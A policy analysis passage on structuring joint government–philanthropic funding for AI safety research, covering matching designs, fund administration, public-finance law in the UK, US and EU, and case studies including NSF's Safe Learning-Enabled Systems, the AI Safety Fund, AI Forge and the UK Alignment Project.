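Project-level matching also gives outside funders influence over public money. A foundation that pays half of a £1 million project in effect steers £500,000 of public money to a team it has chosen, even if government reviewers can still reject the project. In a programme-level match, the foundation increases the size of the fund without choosing which projects it supports.

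Requiring applicants to find a matching partner also takes up their time. If each of the Alignment Project's roughly 800 applicants had spent 20 hours looking for one, they would have spent about 16,000 hours in total, including about 14,800 on proposals that did not win one of the first 60 grants. Asking only shortlisted applicants to find a partner would avoid most of this waste but delay the awards.

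### Which contributions count, and what happens to the rest

The simplest rule is to count only new cash from outside the public sector, and only when it arrives. Otherwise, a foundation could claim a match for a grant it announced last year, or a company could pledge £5 million, trigger the release of £5 million of public money and then pay only half of its pledge. If money from another public body counted, the government would be matching public money with more public money. Computing credits need a separate rule because their list price can be well above what they cost the company donating them.

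The rule should also specify whether a partner may restrict how its contribution is used. If a company offers £3 million for research on a topic that suits its products, a full match would commit another £3 million to the same topic. The government could match only unrestricted money, or match restricted money but keep its own share free for other projects.

If nobody matches some of the public money, officials can let it lapse, which makes the condition credible but in the example costs researchers £8 million. If the treasury agrees in advance, they can instead carry the money over to a second round, which keeps the condition and reduces the loss. They can also spend it on the next proposals in the ranking, which avoids the loss but means the money never depended on a match. Partners who know this may give no more than they would to an unconditional programme, and any who learn of it afterwards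 have reason to distrust the next offer.

A mixed design reduces the loss when a match attracts too little partner money. The government could spend £10 million unconditionally and offer the other £10 million at 1:1. If partners bring £8 million, the total is £26 million, the same as if the government had spent all £20 million unconditionally, so the break-even point falls from £13 million to £8 million. If partners bring only the £6 million they would have given anyway, researchers receive £22 million, compared with £12 million under the full match. The government gives up some bargaining power, but reviewers can start work with a guaranteed budget.

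### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF did not use a match in its joint AI safety programme with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The three published the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023. A learning-enabled system is one with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a medical device that learns from data. The call gave a planned budget of $20 million, split equally between the financial years 2023 and 2024, for about nine awards a year.

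Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years for a smaller project, or up to $1.5 million over four years for a larger one that included experiments on a working system. NSF expected to make up to five smaller awards and four larger ones in each round, which would total $10 million at the maximum sizes. Every proposal had to state in plain English what safety meant for its system and show how the team would test for it. Research on defending systems against deliberate attack was out of scope.

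The philanthropic partners had little control. NSF ran the review and chose the winners. The partners could observe the process and read unattributed reviews, panel summaries and information from the winners' progress reports. Their employees could not take part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. The call also prohibited voluntary cost sharing, as the National Science Board had recommended in 2009, so a university could not improve its chances by offering to pay part of a project's cost.

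Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. If the planned $20 million included this sum, NSF was to contribute $3 for every philanthropic dollar.

The first round funded 11 projects with $10.9 million, slightly more projects and money than planned. *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024) reported NSF's announcement in June 2024, but some winners had known for months. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), an article from the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, had described the laboratory's two awards the previous December.

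Most of the projects on NSF's list concern robots, vehicles, power grids or the general theory of systems that learn by trial and error. A University of Virginia team, for example, generates rare but realistic traffic situations to find faults in self-driving software. A Harvard project on the theory of generative AI safety is one of the few that clearly deal with systems like ChatGPT. Another, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, checks the safety of AI systems that produce their output step by step.

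NSF made further awards from the second round, with work starting in October 2024. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reported $400,000 for a project that combines two ways of training autonomous machines. A Purdue University team received an award to find and repair faults in autonomous vehicles, according to *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, an entry on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems. Both awards run until September 2027. The Georgia Tech project's public abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, lists no outside funder, so it is unclear from the abstract whether any of the philanthropic money paid for the project.

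NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now labelled "Archived" and gives no total for the second round. The label means that researchers can no longer apply and that the partnership did not become a permanent source of money. It is not evidence that the programme failed, because the original call covered only two years.

The programme was a fixed joint contribution, not a strict match. The call set no ratio and didn't make one funder's payment depend on another's, and Open Philanthropy's published grant description gives a flat sum with no such condition. A strict match would probably have funded less research. If NSF had $15 million of its own and had offered it at 1:1, Open Philanthropy's $5 million would have released only $5 million of it, for a total of $10 million instead of $20 million. By the break-even formula, Open Philanthropy would have had to give more than $10 million,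 twice its actual grant, for the match to fund more research than the fixed contribution did.

How much the $5 million added depends on what NSF would have done without it. If the partnership persuaded NSF to create the programme, a fairly small gift drew up to $15 million of public money into AI safety. The gift added much less if NSF would have funded similar teams and work anyway. The evidence is mixed. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* notes that most of the funded investigators came from control theory, computer-controlled physical systems, or formal methods, which use mathematics to check that software meets its specification. NSF already supported much research of this kind through other grants. But the call required applicants to define and test safety explicitly, and excluded work that improved safety only as a by-product of better performance.

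Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, but much of the money went to projects on robots and vehicles. It had agreed to let NSF select the projects, so its main chance to influence the results came before the call opened, when the partners agreed on its scope, which also affected who applied. A funder that wants work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should negotiate the wording of the scope before it discusses the matching ratio.

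## Deciding who holds the money and who signs the grants

Open Philanthropy paid its $5 million to NSF, which signed the grants to researchers. Open Philanthropy could instead have shared NSF's review and then signed its own grants, or both funders could have paid an intermediary, a non-profit or other body that receives, holds or pays out money on funders' behalf. The arrangement determines who can turn down a project and who loses money when a grant goes wrong, and it affects how much an outsider can find out afterwards.

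### Paying into the public body's budget

Suppose a foundation wants to give £1 to a ministry's research programme. The two first agree in writing what the pound is for. The foundation then transfers it, and the ministry's finance team records it separately from tax money. Reviewers rank the proposals, officials choose from the ranking, and the ministry signs a grant with a university. The university pays the researcher and, under many government grants, claims the pound back from the ministry afterwards.

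Only the ministry can refuse a project. The foundation has its influence earlier, when it negotiates what the money is for, although a donor that pays in instalments can also threaten to stop paying. The ministry also bears most of the risk. If a grantee commits fraud, the ministry has to try to recover the money and explain the loss to the legislature, even if half of it came from the foundation. The university usually covers ordinary overspending, because the grant agreement sets a maximum payment.

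Freedom-of-information law covers more records on this route than on the other two. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to information that a public authority holds, so a journalist can ask the ministry for its reviewers' scores and its emails with the foundation. The ministry can sometimes withhold material that the foundation supplied in confidence, or material whose release would harm someone's commercial interests.

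If a donor withdraws, the ministry can be left short of money. Suppose it has signed £10 million of grants expecting £4 million from the foundation, and the foundation stops after paying £1 million. The ministry is still bound by the grants, so it has to find £3 million elsewhere or end some projects early. It can avoid this by signing grants only for money it has already received, but researchers then start later.

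A public body can still show which funders backed which projects. When NSF announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes in 2023, it named the funders of six of them. For example, NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM funded the cybersecurity institute led by the University of California, Santa Barbara. The announcement did not give each funder's share.

### Reviewing together and granting separately

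In a coordinated fund, the foundation keeps its money in its own account while a joint panel ranks the proposals. The foundation then chooses from the ranking, signs its own grant and pays the university directly.

Each funder can refuse to pay for a project but cannot stop the other from paying. A team that asked for £1 million may therefore get £600,000 from the ministry and nothing from the foundation, and £600,000 may be too little to do the work. Funders can mostly avoid this by each funding whole projects and splitting only those too large for either to fund alone. Most researchers then sign one contract and write one set of reports.

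Each funder bears the losses from fraud on its own grants. When two funders split a project, a careless or dishonest team can also charge the same salary to both grants, and neither funder will notice unless it sees the other's budget.

People can use a freedom-of-information request to get the panel's papers, and anything the foundation sent, from the ministry, but the foundation's internal discussion of what to fund stays private. This arrangement is also the easiest to leave, because the foundation's existing grants continue under their own contracts and only the next call is smaller.

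### Paying through an intermediary

On this route the foundation pays its pound to the intermediary, and the ministry may do the same. If the intermediary charges 8 percent, 92p of each pound is left for grants. A board, a panel or the intermediary's staff choose the projects, and the intermediary signs the grants and pays the universities. An intermediary can also just help with administration, as Renaissance Philanthropy did for OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

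A fair comparison is between an intermediary's fee and the salaries of a ministry's grant officers. The intermediary looks expensive because its fee comes out of the donor's money, while the ministry pays those salaries from another budget line.

The funders' agreement determines who can refuse a project. If the agreement doesn't cover this, the intermediary decides, because it signs the contract. All the funders in the pool share losses from fraud, so a ministry can lose money on a project it voted against. A small non-profit may also lack the reserves to cover an overspend, in which case the funders have to add money to the fund or leave researchers unpaid.

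Public access to the records is weakest on this route. The British Act covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf, but an independent fund can argue that its papers are its own. American law is narrower. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that a private grantee's research data were not agency records, because the agency had never obtained them. A ministry that wants its decisions to be open should therefore require the fund to give it a copy of the scores and the reasons for each award. A public host does not guarantee access either. ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's public backers, is not covered by the British Act.

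A departing funder cannot simply take its pound back, because the pool may already have promised it to a researcher.

### What the public-finance rules allow

**United Kingdom.** A British government department can keep outside income only if Parliament and the Treasury have authorised it to. Otherwise it must pay the money into the Consolidated Fund, the government's current account. HM Treasury's *Consolidated Fund Account 2025-26* classes such payments as Consolidated Fund Extra Receipts. A foundation's contribution would then go towards general government spending, such as pensions and roads. Similarly, Scottish Government departments may keep a cash gift if they have the necessary legal powers.

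Section 5.10 of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rule book for public spending, requires bodies with several sources of funding to keep and account for each source separately, so that they can apply the right conditions to each. They can rarely use money given for one purpose for another, and only with Treasury approval. A true pooled fund, in which no one tracks where each pound came from, is therefore awkward to run inside a department. The department can still run one programme with several donors, but it has to know how much each donor's money paid for, so it should have little difficulty publishing what each partner contributed.

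Unusual terms add time. HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance* requires a department to treat a transaction outside the agreed criteria as "novel, contentious or repercussive", and to get Treasury approval before committing any money. (Repercussive spending could create costs or precedents elsewhere in government.) The Treasury's view of what belongs in these categories is binding, according to a Treasury letter to accounting officers, the officials who answer to Parliament for each body's spending. A foundation's veto over public grants would probably count as novel under the guidance attached to that letter, *Novel, contentious or repercussive spending*, so officials should ask the Treasury before offering one.

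A separate standard, the Cabinet Office's *Government Functional Standard GovS 015*, governs how departments pay grants. It applies to the heads of departments and arm's-length bodies and to the officials responsible for each grant scheme. Its supporting requirement on *Risk, controls and assurance* calls for a fraud-risk assessment of every scheme, in proportion to the scheme's value and activities. The accompanying *Guidance for General Grants* covers only grants that departments and their arm's-length bodies make with Exchequer funding. A foundation that signs its own grants in a coordinated fund can therefore use its own procedures, which matters if it approves some grants within weeks. An intermediary spending public money has less freedom, because the department will normally pass on its own obligations through the contract.

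**United States.** The Miscellaneous Receipts Act (31 U.S.C. § 3302(b)) requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, and only Congress can then decide how to spend it. Because of this rule and Congress's constitutional control of spending, an agency may not add outside money to the budget Congress gave it unless a statute permits it. Lawyers call this restriction the "bar on augmentation" and the statutory permission "gift authority".

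Section 1870(f) of title 42 allows NSF to receive and use donations, provided the donor imposes no restriction except that NSF spend the money on one or more of its general purposes. Read literally, this prevents a donor from reserving a vote on individual grants, which is consistent with Open Philanthropy's role as an observer in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Section 1522 of title 15 allows the Secretary of Commerce to accept gifts that help the department's work. That power should extend to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of a Commerce agency. Officials elsewhere need to find an equivalent statute before they approach a donor.

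An American agency also can't sign grants that depend on a promised donation until the money arrives, because the Antideficiency Act (31 U.S.C. § 1341) bars officials from committing money before it is available. An intermediary may avoid some of these limits because its donors' money never enters the Treasury. Agency lawyers would still need to check that the donors were not paying for something the agency itself has to fund.

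**European Union.** Revenue in the EU budget normally goes into a general fund that pays for all spending. Article 21 of the Financial Regulation, Regulation 2024/2509, makes an exception for assigned revenue, which the EU must use for a specific item of expenditure. Assigned revenue includes earmarked income from foundations, subsidies, gifts and bequests, so the European Commission can accept a foundation's money for a named research programme. Unspent outside contributions carry over to the next year automatically, which removes much of the year-end pressure that British departments face every March. The European Parliament and the Council must authorise a donation of €50,000 or more if accepting it creates costs above 10 percent of its value.

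For a first collaboration in Britain or the United States, these rules favour a coordinated fund, because the donor's money never becomes public money. Paying into the public budget suits a donor that has no grants staff and is content to let the government choose the grants. An intermediary is most useful when several funders want to decide jointly and none can lawfully or comfortably hold the others' money.

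### The AI Safety Fund

The largest AI companies already have a pooled fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in October 2023 helped to set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The other backers are Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds much AI safety work. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists no government backers. The fund is still a useful comparison because it shows what can happen to a pool when its intermediary fails.

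At first, the companies had the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administer the fund instead of holding the money themselves. The Frontier Model Forum described the fund as independently administered by an entity called Meridian Prime. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum then began to manage the fund directly.

Moving the fund from Meridian to the Forum weakened its independence. An industry body founded by four frontier developers now manages money meant partly for independent, standardised evaluations of frontier models. Critics of those companies have more reason than before to doubt that their proposals will get a neutral hearing, although the Forum may run the fund fairly and still answers to the philanthropic backers. If a government had been among the backers, the Forum would have taken over managing its money too, unless the agreement had provided for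 another successor.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first began in April 2024. For the second, it called for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each.

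The grantees included the University of Toronto, Morgan State University, FAR.AI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Applications had closed in January 2025, eleven months before the announcement. Meridian closed midway through that period, which may have slowed the work, but some grantees probably had their money well before the Forum published the list.

The fund's remit has narrowed, and the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on tightly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. This is sensible for a small balance, since a broad call would attract many applicants for very few grants. But a government that had joined to support a wide range of ideas would welcome the change less. A public partner would want the right to approve such a change or take back its share.

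### AI Forge

AI Forge is an American programme in which a non-profit administers public money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, developed it with NSF and in close collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme covers AI interpretability (making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people), adversarial robustness (making systems withstand deliberate attack) and AI control. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a forum of universities, companies and government bodies will identify, fund and manage the projects.

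The government's share of AI Forge is fairly clear, but the companies' part is vaguer. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, a Department of War release republished by the Caribbean news site The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists AI Forge at $40 million among the initial subjects of an agreement between the department and NSF. It gives neither the period nor each agency's share. NSF wants the forum to combine academic talent with frontier-scale computing, models and expertise, but it does not mention cash from companies. AI Forge may therefore turn out to be a joint fund of government agencies with industry advice and equipment, rather than co-funding in the financial sense.

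The intermediary is Riverside Research. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the forum's website, describes how Riverside works with the forum's Governing Council. Riverside sends the call to member universities and passes their short proposals to the Council. The Council invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day and chooses the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the Council.

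The Council makes the main decisions, but Riverside must approve any outside partners or consultants, and the government must approve any open-source licence other than the one it recommends. GovSignals names 13 government sponsors but not the members of the Council, so an outsider cannot tell whether companies vote on which teams get public money.

DARPA envisaged projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more in *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information that preceded the first call. The first call limited each project to $1.5 million, with computing costs estimated separately. At that limit, $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects before any administration or computing costs. Each university may submit one proposal per round, and the organisers expect a new round about every six months.

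DARPA also asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard clauses within 30 days of selection. An intermediary like Riverside can perhaps negotiate faster than a government contracting office, but the time it can save is limited because it has to pass the government's conditions on to the universities, whose lawyers still have to read them.

The programme gives companies better access to information than it gives the public. DARPA told universities that it would share their responses with company representatives who joined the forum, but would not release them to the public. Anyone could still request DARPA's copies under the US Freedom of Information Act, although the agency could withhold confidential commercial information.

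Riverside has other business with DARPA, so it has little incentive to resist DARPA's wishes. In October, Riverside Research (2026), which calls itself a national security non-profit, announced that it and Oklahoma State University had won DARPA funding to develop a radar sensor. This dependence is not a serious problem while DARPA is the main funder and only universities and military academies can lead bids, because Riverside does not compete with the applicants. If companies or foundations put in large sums, they would have good reason to ask for an administrator that depends less on DARPA.

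AI Forge is too new to judge by results. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request in June 2026, and NSF planned to launch the forum that summer. In late August, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first round has since closed to applicants and the date of the next has not been announced. In late October, DARPA's page still described the forum in the future tense and listed no awards.

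### What the funders' agreement has to settle

Funders that keep their money separate need only a short agreement on the call, the panel and the exchange of information, but a pool needs a much more extensive one. The table sets out the main terms for a pool to which a ministry contributes. The suggested terms assume that the ministry wants open research and has to account for public money. Other funders may have good reasons to choose different terms.

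| Term | What the funders need to decide | A reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which research qualifies, and who can change the scope | A written scope that changes only with every funder's consent |
| Votes | Whether votes follow money, and who breaks a tie | One vote per funder on policy; an expert panel ranks the projects |
| Vetoes | Who can block a project, and on what grounds | Only for illegality, fraud risk or national security, with written reasons within ten working days |
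| Fees | What the intermediary may charge, and who keeps the interest on the balance | A fixed percentage; interest goes to grants |
| Intellectual property | Who owns the results, and who may use them | The university owns them and releases them under an open licence, as AI Forge prefers |
| Publication | Whether a funder can see, delay or stop a paper | Researchers decide, after a short review for dangerous details |
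| Exit | How much notice a funder gives, and what it still owes | Six months' notice; the funder pays its share of every grant already signed |
| Leftover money | Who gets the balance when the fund closes | Refunds in proportion to contributions, unless all agree to a final round |

Funders are usually not cautious enough about vetoes, because they see each one as a safeguard and overlook the combined effect. If three funders each independently block 10 percent of the recommended projects, only about 73 percent survive (0.9³). The blocked projects are likely to include the most unusual ones, which a fund for a young field has most reason to support. A ministry can limit this loss by asking for a veto that covers only its legal duties.

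The exit term prevents the most expensive dispute. Suppose a ministry promises a pool £10 million, a foundation £6 million and a company £4 million, and the pool signs £18 million of grants. The foundation then leaves after paying £3 million. The pool can now expect only £17 million, £1 million less than it owes. If nobody has agreed who covers the gap, the ministry will probably come under the most pressure to pay, because researchers and journalists can embarrass it most easily. An exit term requiring the foundation to pay its share of signed grants would close the gap.

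The agreement should treat the intermediary's own departure the same way. It can name a successor or require all the funders to vote on one. It can also require the old administrator to hand over the money, contracts and records within a fixed time. The Meridian Institute's closure shows this is a practical risk even over two years.

The funders have different interests in what happens to leftover money. If £2 million remains at the end, proportional refunds would return £1 million to the ministry, £600,000 to the foundation and £400,000 to the company. The foundation can spend its share on another AI safety grant the next day, but the ministry may have to surrender its share to the treasury. A ministry that wants the money to stay in research should therefore secure agreement to a final round of grants, including the treasury's consent, before it pays anything in.

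## The Alignment Project, from call to grants

Funders can avoid many of these disputes by sharing a call for proposals but keeping their money separate, as the Alignment Project mostly does. AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with nine partners and over £15 million, and invited other governments, companies and philanthropists to join later. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three kinds of support for researchers: grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for companies.

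### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, due by 10 September. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set limits of 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant papers or other outputs. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. Doctoral students could join a team, but could lead one only if the university employed them. AISI was willing to match independent researchers with an organisation to administer the grant.

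The UK AI Security Institute published five criteria in *How to apply*. A proposal had to be relevant to alignment, feasible, original and likely to produce something usable, and the team had to look capable of delivering it within the budget. Strength on one criterion could not make up for failure on another.

The selection criteria did not include whether the research would happen without the grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* shows that the institute's Challenge Fund, which had no outside funders, had included this criterion. Applicants nearly always claim to need the money, so asking them may achieve little on its own, but reviewers could have compared their answers with the team's other funding.

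*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains who made each decision. Experts called research sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest. AISI then assigned a sponsor to each shortlisted team, and the two worked together for three or four weeks on the team's methods, risks and budget. Teams submitted full applications by 15 October. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed these applications, because people who have helped to write a proposal tend to favour it. A selection board made the final decisions.

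The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It therefore funded about 7.5 percent of all applications and nearly 60 percent of those shortlisted. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to DSIT.

The independent panel had less influence than its place at the end of the process suggests. AISI's sponsors reviewed proposals at the first stage, where about 700 of the 740 rejections came, so a proposal that looked odd to them never reached the panel. This is an efficient way to handle 800 forms, and AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. But a government that wants variety should also include some outside reviewers at that stage.

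AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline, so the sponsors would have had to review about 160 applications per working day unless they started early. The smaller Challenge Fund had allowed two to four weeks for the same step. AISI planned to notify winners by 19 November but announced the awards on 20 February 2026, though some winners may have known sooner. The approximately 700 teams that missed the shortlist received no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether to improve their idea or abandon it.

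### One call, several funders

The Alignment Project resembles a pooled fund in that applicants used one website, one form and one set of research priorities. However, AISI warned them in its application guidance that each funder could score full applications by its own criteria. It also warned in *How to apply* that other funders could issue their own terms. The standard agreement DSIT published covers only the projects it pays for.

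In Canada, for example, CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, paid for four projects through that programme (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Funding for companies worked differently. The UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, told them to expect extra terms from the funding partners. AISI explained that private funders might invest in a company in exchange for shares instead of giving it a grant.

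This flexibility let new funders join halfway through the round, as OpenAI did, without renegotiating a common contract.

The flexibility created uncertainty for applicants, who wrote their proposals without knowing whose terms would apply. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for projects in the programme generally. Two years is enough for a substantial study, but six months is barely enough to recruit a postdoctoral researcher and get useful work from them. A team therefore had to guess the length of its project before it could budget sensibly.

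AISI gave no reason for the shorter limit. Annual budgets may explain it, since a four-month project starting in late November would finish just before the end of the British financial year. AISI was willing to consider later starts and to allow time for recruitment.

Forty-one shortlisted proposals received no grant. AISI's announcement doesn't show how many of them the panel rated highly, so outsiders cannot tell whether any failed only because no individual funder wanted them.

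### The terms of a DSIT grant

AISI required every applicant to pass due diligence before an award. It checked the organisation's legal registration, finances and fraud risk, and the funding partners could make their own checks. A business also had to show that it had received no more than £315,000 in certain small public subsidies over the previous three financial years. Universities and charities were generally exempt from this limit.

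DSIT's example agreement also makes Treasury approval a condition of payment. It does not specify whether the Treasury approves each grant or the whole programme. Either way, another government that copies this procedure should get its finance ministry's approval before publishing award dates.

The grant covers all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, software, travel and small equipment. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* gives teams three options for overheads, which are shared running costs such as rent and administration. A team can claim nothing, claim 20 percent of its labour costs without further paperwork (£40,000 on £200,000 of salaries), or calculate its actual overheads and submit the figures for review. A university with overheads above 20 percent must either cover the difference itself or wait longer for approval.

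DSIT pays monthly in arrears, so the grantee spends its own money first. Suppose a university starts a six-month, £300,000 project in January and spends £50,000 a month. It has to claim January's costs by the tenth working day of February, and DSIT then has 30 days from approving the claim to pay it. Even if DSIT approves the claim at once, the first payment may not arrive until the middle of March, by which time the university has spent £125,000.

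A large university can easily cover that sum, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI could make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. A foundation that joins such a programme could lend small grantees their first three months' costs, which would let DSIT keep its usual protection against paying for work that was not done.

The agreement also provides for monthly reports against milestones. These suit a team building software better than a mathematician trying to prove a theorem, who may have nothing to show until the proof works. AISI told applicants it would adjust reporting to the length and value of each project, which should help if sponsors use their discretion generously.

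AISI told applicants that it allowed co-funding as long as they declared it, but DSIT's contract is stricter. A grantee has to tell DSIT the source, amount and purpose of any match funding before receiving it, and DSIT can refuse permission. DSIT can also stop a grant and demand repayment if the grantee takes money from an organisation whose activities seem likely to damage DSIT's reputation. These clauses let the government prevent double payment and embarrassing partnerships, but they also give it a say over a foundation's gift to the same team. DSIT probably prepared the contract in a hurry, since the published version still includes a comment beside the repayment clause in which an official asks whether it needs changing.

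Either side can end the grant agreement with 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. DSIT does not cover the cost of ending staff contracts, so a university that has hired someone for a year bears most of the risk. With reasonable written notice, DSIT can also change the size of the grant or the work it pays for.

**Results and records.** The grantee owns its results, but DSIT gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use them to support other projects. DSIT could, for example, give one team's testing software to another. The contract does not require an open licence, which would allow anyone to use the results without asking. Grantees may spend the money on publishing their research. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and its funder, and that investors might have commercial concerns. It advised them to settle this with the funder before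 releasing results. It would have been better for a public programme to guarantee publication from the start, with exceptions only for dangerous details.

DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, can inspect a grantee's use of the money for up to seven years after the agreement ends. DSIT may publish the agreement with confidential parts removed, and grantees must help it answer freedom-of-information requests. These terms don't automatically apply to a project that another funder pays for under its own contract.

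### What the projects study

AISI wanted to bring new fields into alignment research. The projects it has described draw on computer science, physics, statistics and economics, which suggests that it did.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part records where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, so the model can separate facts from opinions. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a third checks them. The proposer and the checker communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, so the award needed careful handling of conflicts of interest.

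Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal settings during training. Training can produce many models that all perform well, and with today's optimisers it is hard to predict which one will result. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and examine whether developers can use its predictability to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. Predictability at a larger scale would not guarantee that developers can steer training, because they could know the odds of getting a misaligned model without being able to change them.

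The economists at Yale and MIT are studying memory as well as incentives. An AI system can be designed to forget, which may give its overseers ways to influence its behaviour that would not work with people. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy is also on a second funded team, led by John Duchi, that studies what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

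These descriptions cover planned work rather than findings. A 24-month project that started soon after the awards would run until early 2028, although AISI's own short projects could have finished by autumn 2026. Every team must submit a final report on its findings, deliverables and impact, and the Alignment Project's staff check whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. AISI's guidance does not commit it to publishing these reports.

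### Who contributed what

OpenAI's contribution is the best documented. OpenAI committed its £5.6 million after AISI had collected and reviewed the proposals, when the call and the criteria were already months old. This timing supports OpenAI's claim that it did not influence the selection, at least in the first round. The money would cover about 12 grants of average size, assuming the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each.

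OpenAI did not say whether Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer the grant, holds the money, charges a fee or signs the agreements with researchers. These arrangements affect public access to the records, because DSIT's audit and disclosure terms apply only to DSIT's own grants unless the funders have agreed otherwise.

The launch and February announcements, together with the funders' own statements, give the following picture.

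| Contributor | Stated sum | Form of support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5m (about £5.6m) | Grant, with help from Renaissance Philanthropy |
| AWS | Up to £5m | Cloud computing credits |
| CIFAR, with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | $1m, presumably Canadian | Grants to Canadian projects |
| AISI | Not stated | Grants through DSIT, and expert support |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Funding, of an unspecified kind |
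| Anthropic | Not stated | Not specified |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | Not specified |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Not stated | Not specified |
| UKRI and ARIA | Not stated | Not specified |
| Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Not stated | Not specified |

The stated cash contributions add up to a little over £6 million, less than a quarter of the £27 million total. The most important missing figure is AISI's own contribution. Without it, nobody outside the coalition can work out how much outside money came with each pound of public money, or compare the project with a 1:1 match.

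The total rose by £12 million in February. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, so the other £6.4 million came from Microsoft, the other new partners or larger contributions by existing ones, and would include any extra money from AISI, UKRI or ARIA.

AISI has not made clear whether the £27 million total includes the AWS credits. The launch announcement listed them separately from the grants, and AISI told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals". Both suggest that the total excludes the credits, but neither confirms it. If the total includes £5 million of credits, the rest comes to £22 million, and the average per project falls from £450,000 to about £370,000. AISI has also not said whether the total includes the venture capital.

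The British government gave the original total as "over £15 million", while Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that the coalition planned to spend "up to $20 million". The two amounts were about equal at the time, but the British figure was a minimum and the American one a maximum.

The official descriptions of the £27 million also changed. In February, DSIT and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both called it funding "available" for alignment research, and in June AISI still described the project as a fund of over £27 million. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. A second round needed new money if AISI and its partners had already awarded the full amount, but otherwise some of it may have remained. OpenAI's statement that its grant would fund more projects in the current round fits the later description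 better, but it doesn't account for the other contributions.

### The second round

In February, DSIT and AISI both announced that a second round would open in summer 2026. By 13 August, the project's website said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason. The website also said that AISI expected to run further academic grant programmes, and it directed researchers to AISI's grants page.

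In May that page still described the Challenge Fund and AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, which had selected 20 projects on risks from the use of AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy. A new academic programme could continue much of the Alignment Project's work, but companies might not be eligible, and AISI had not said whether the outside funders would take part.

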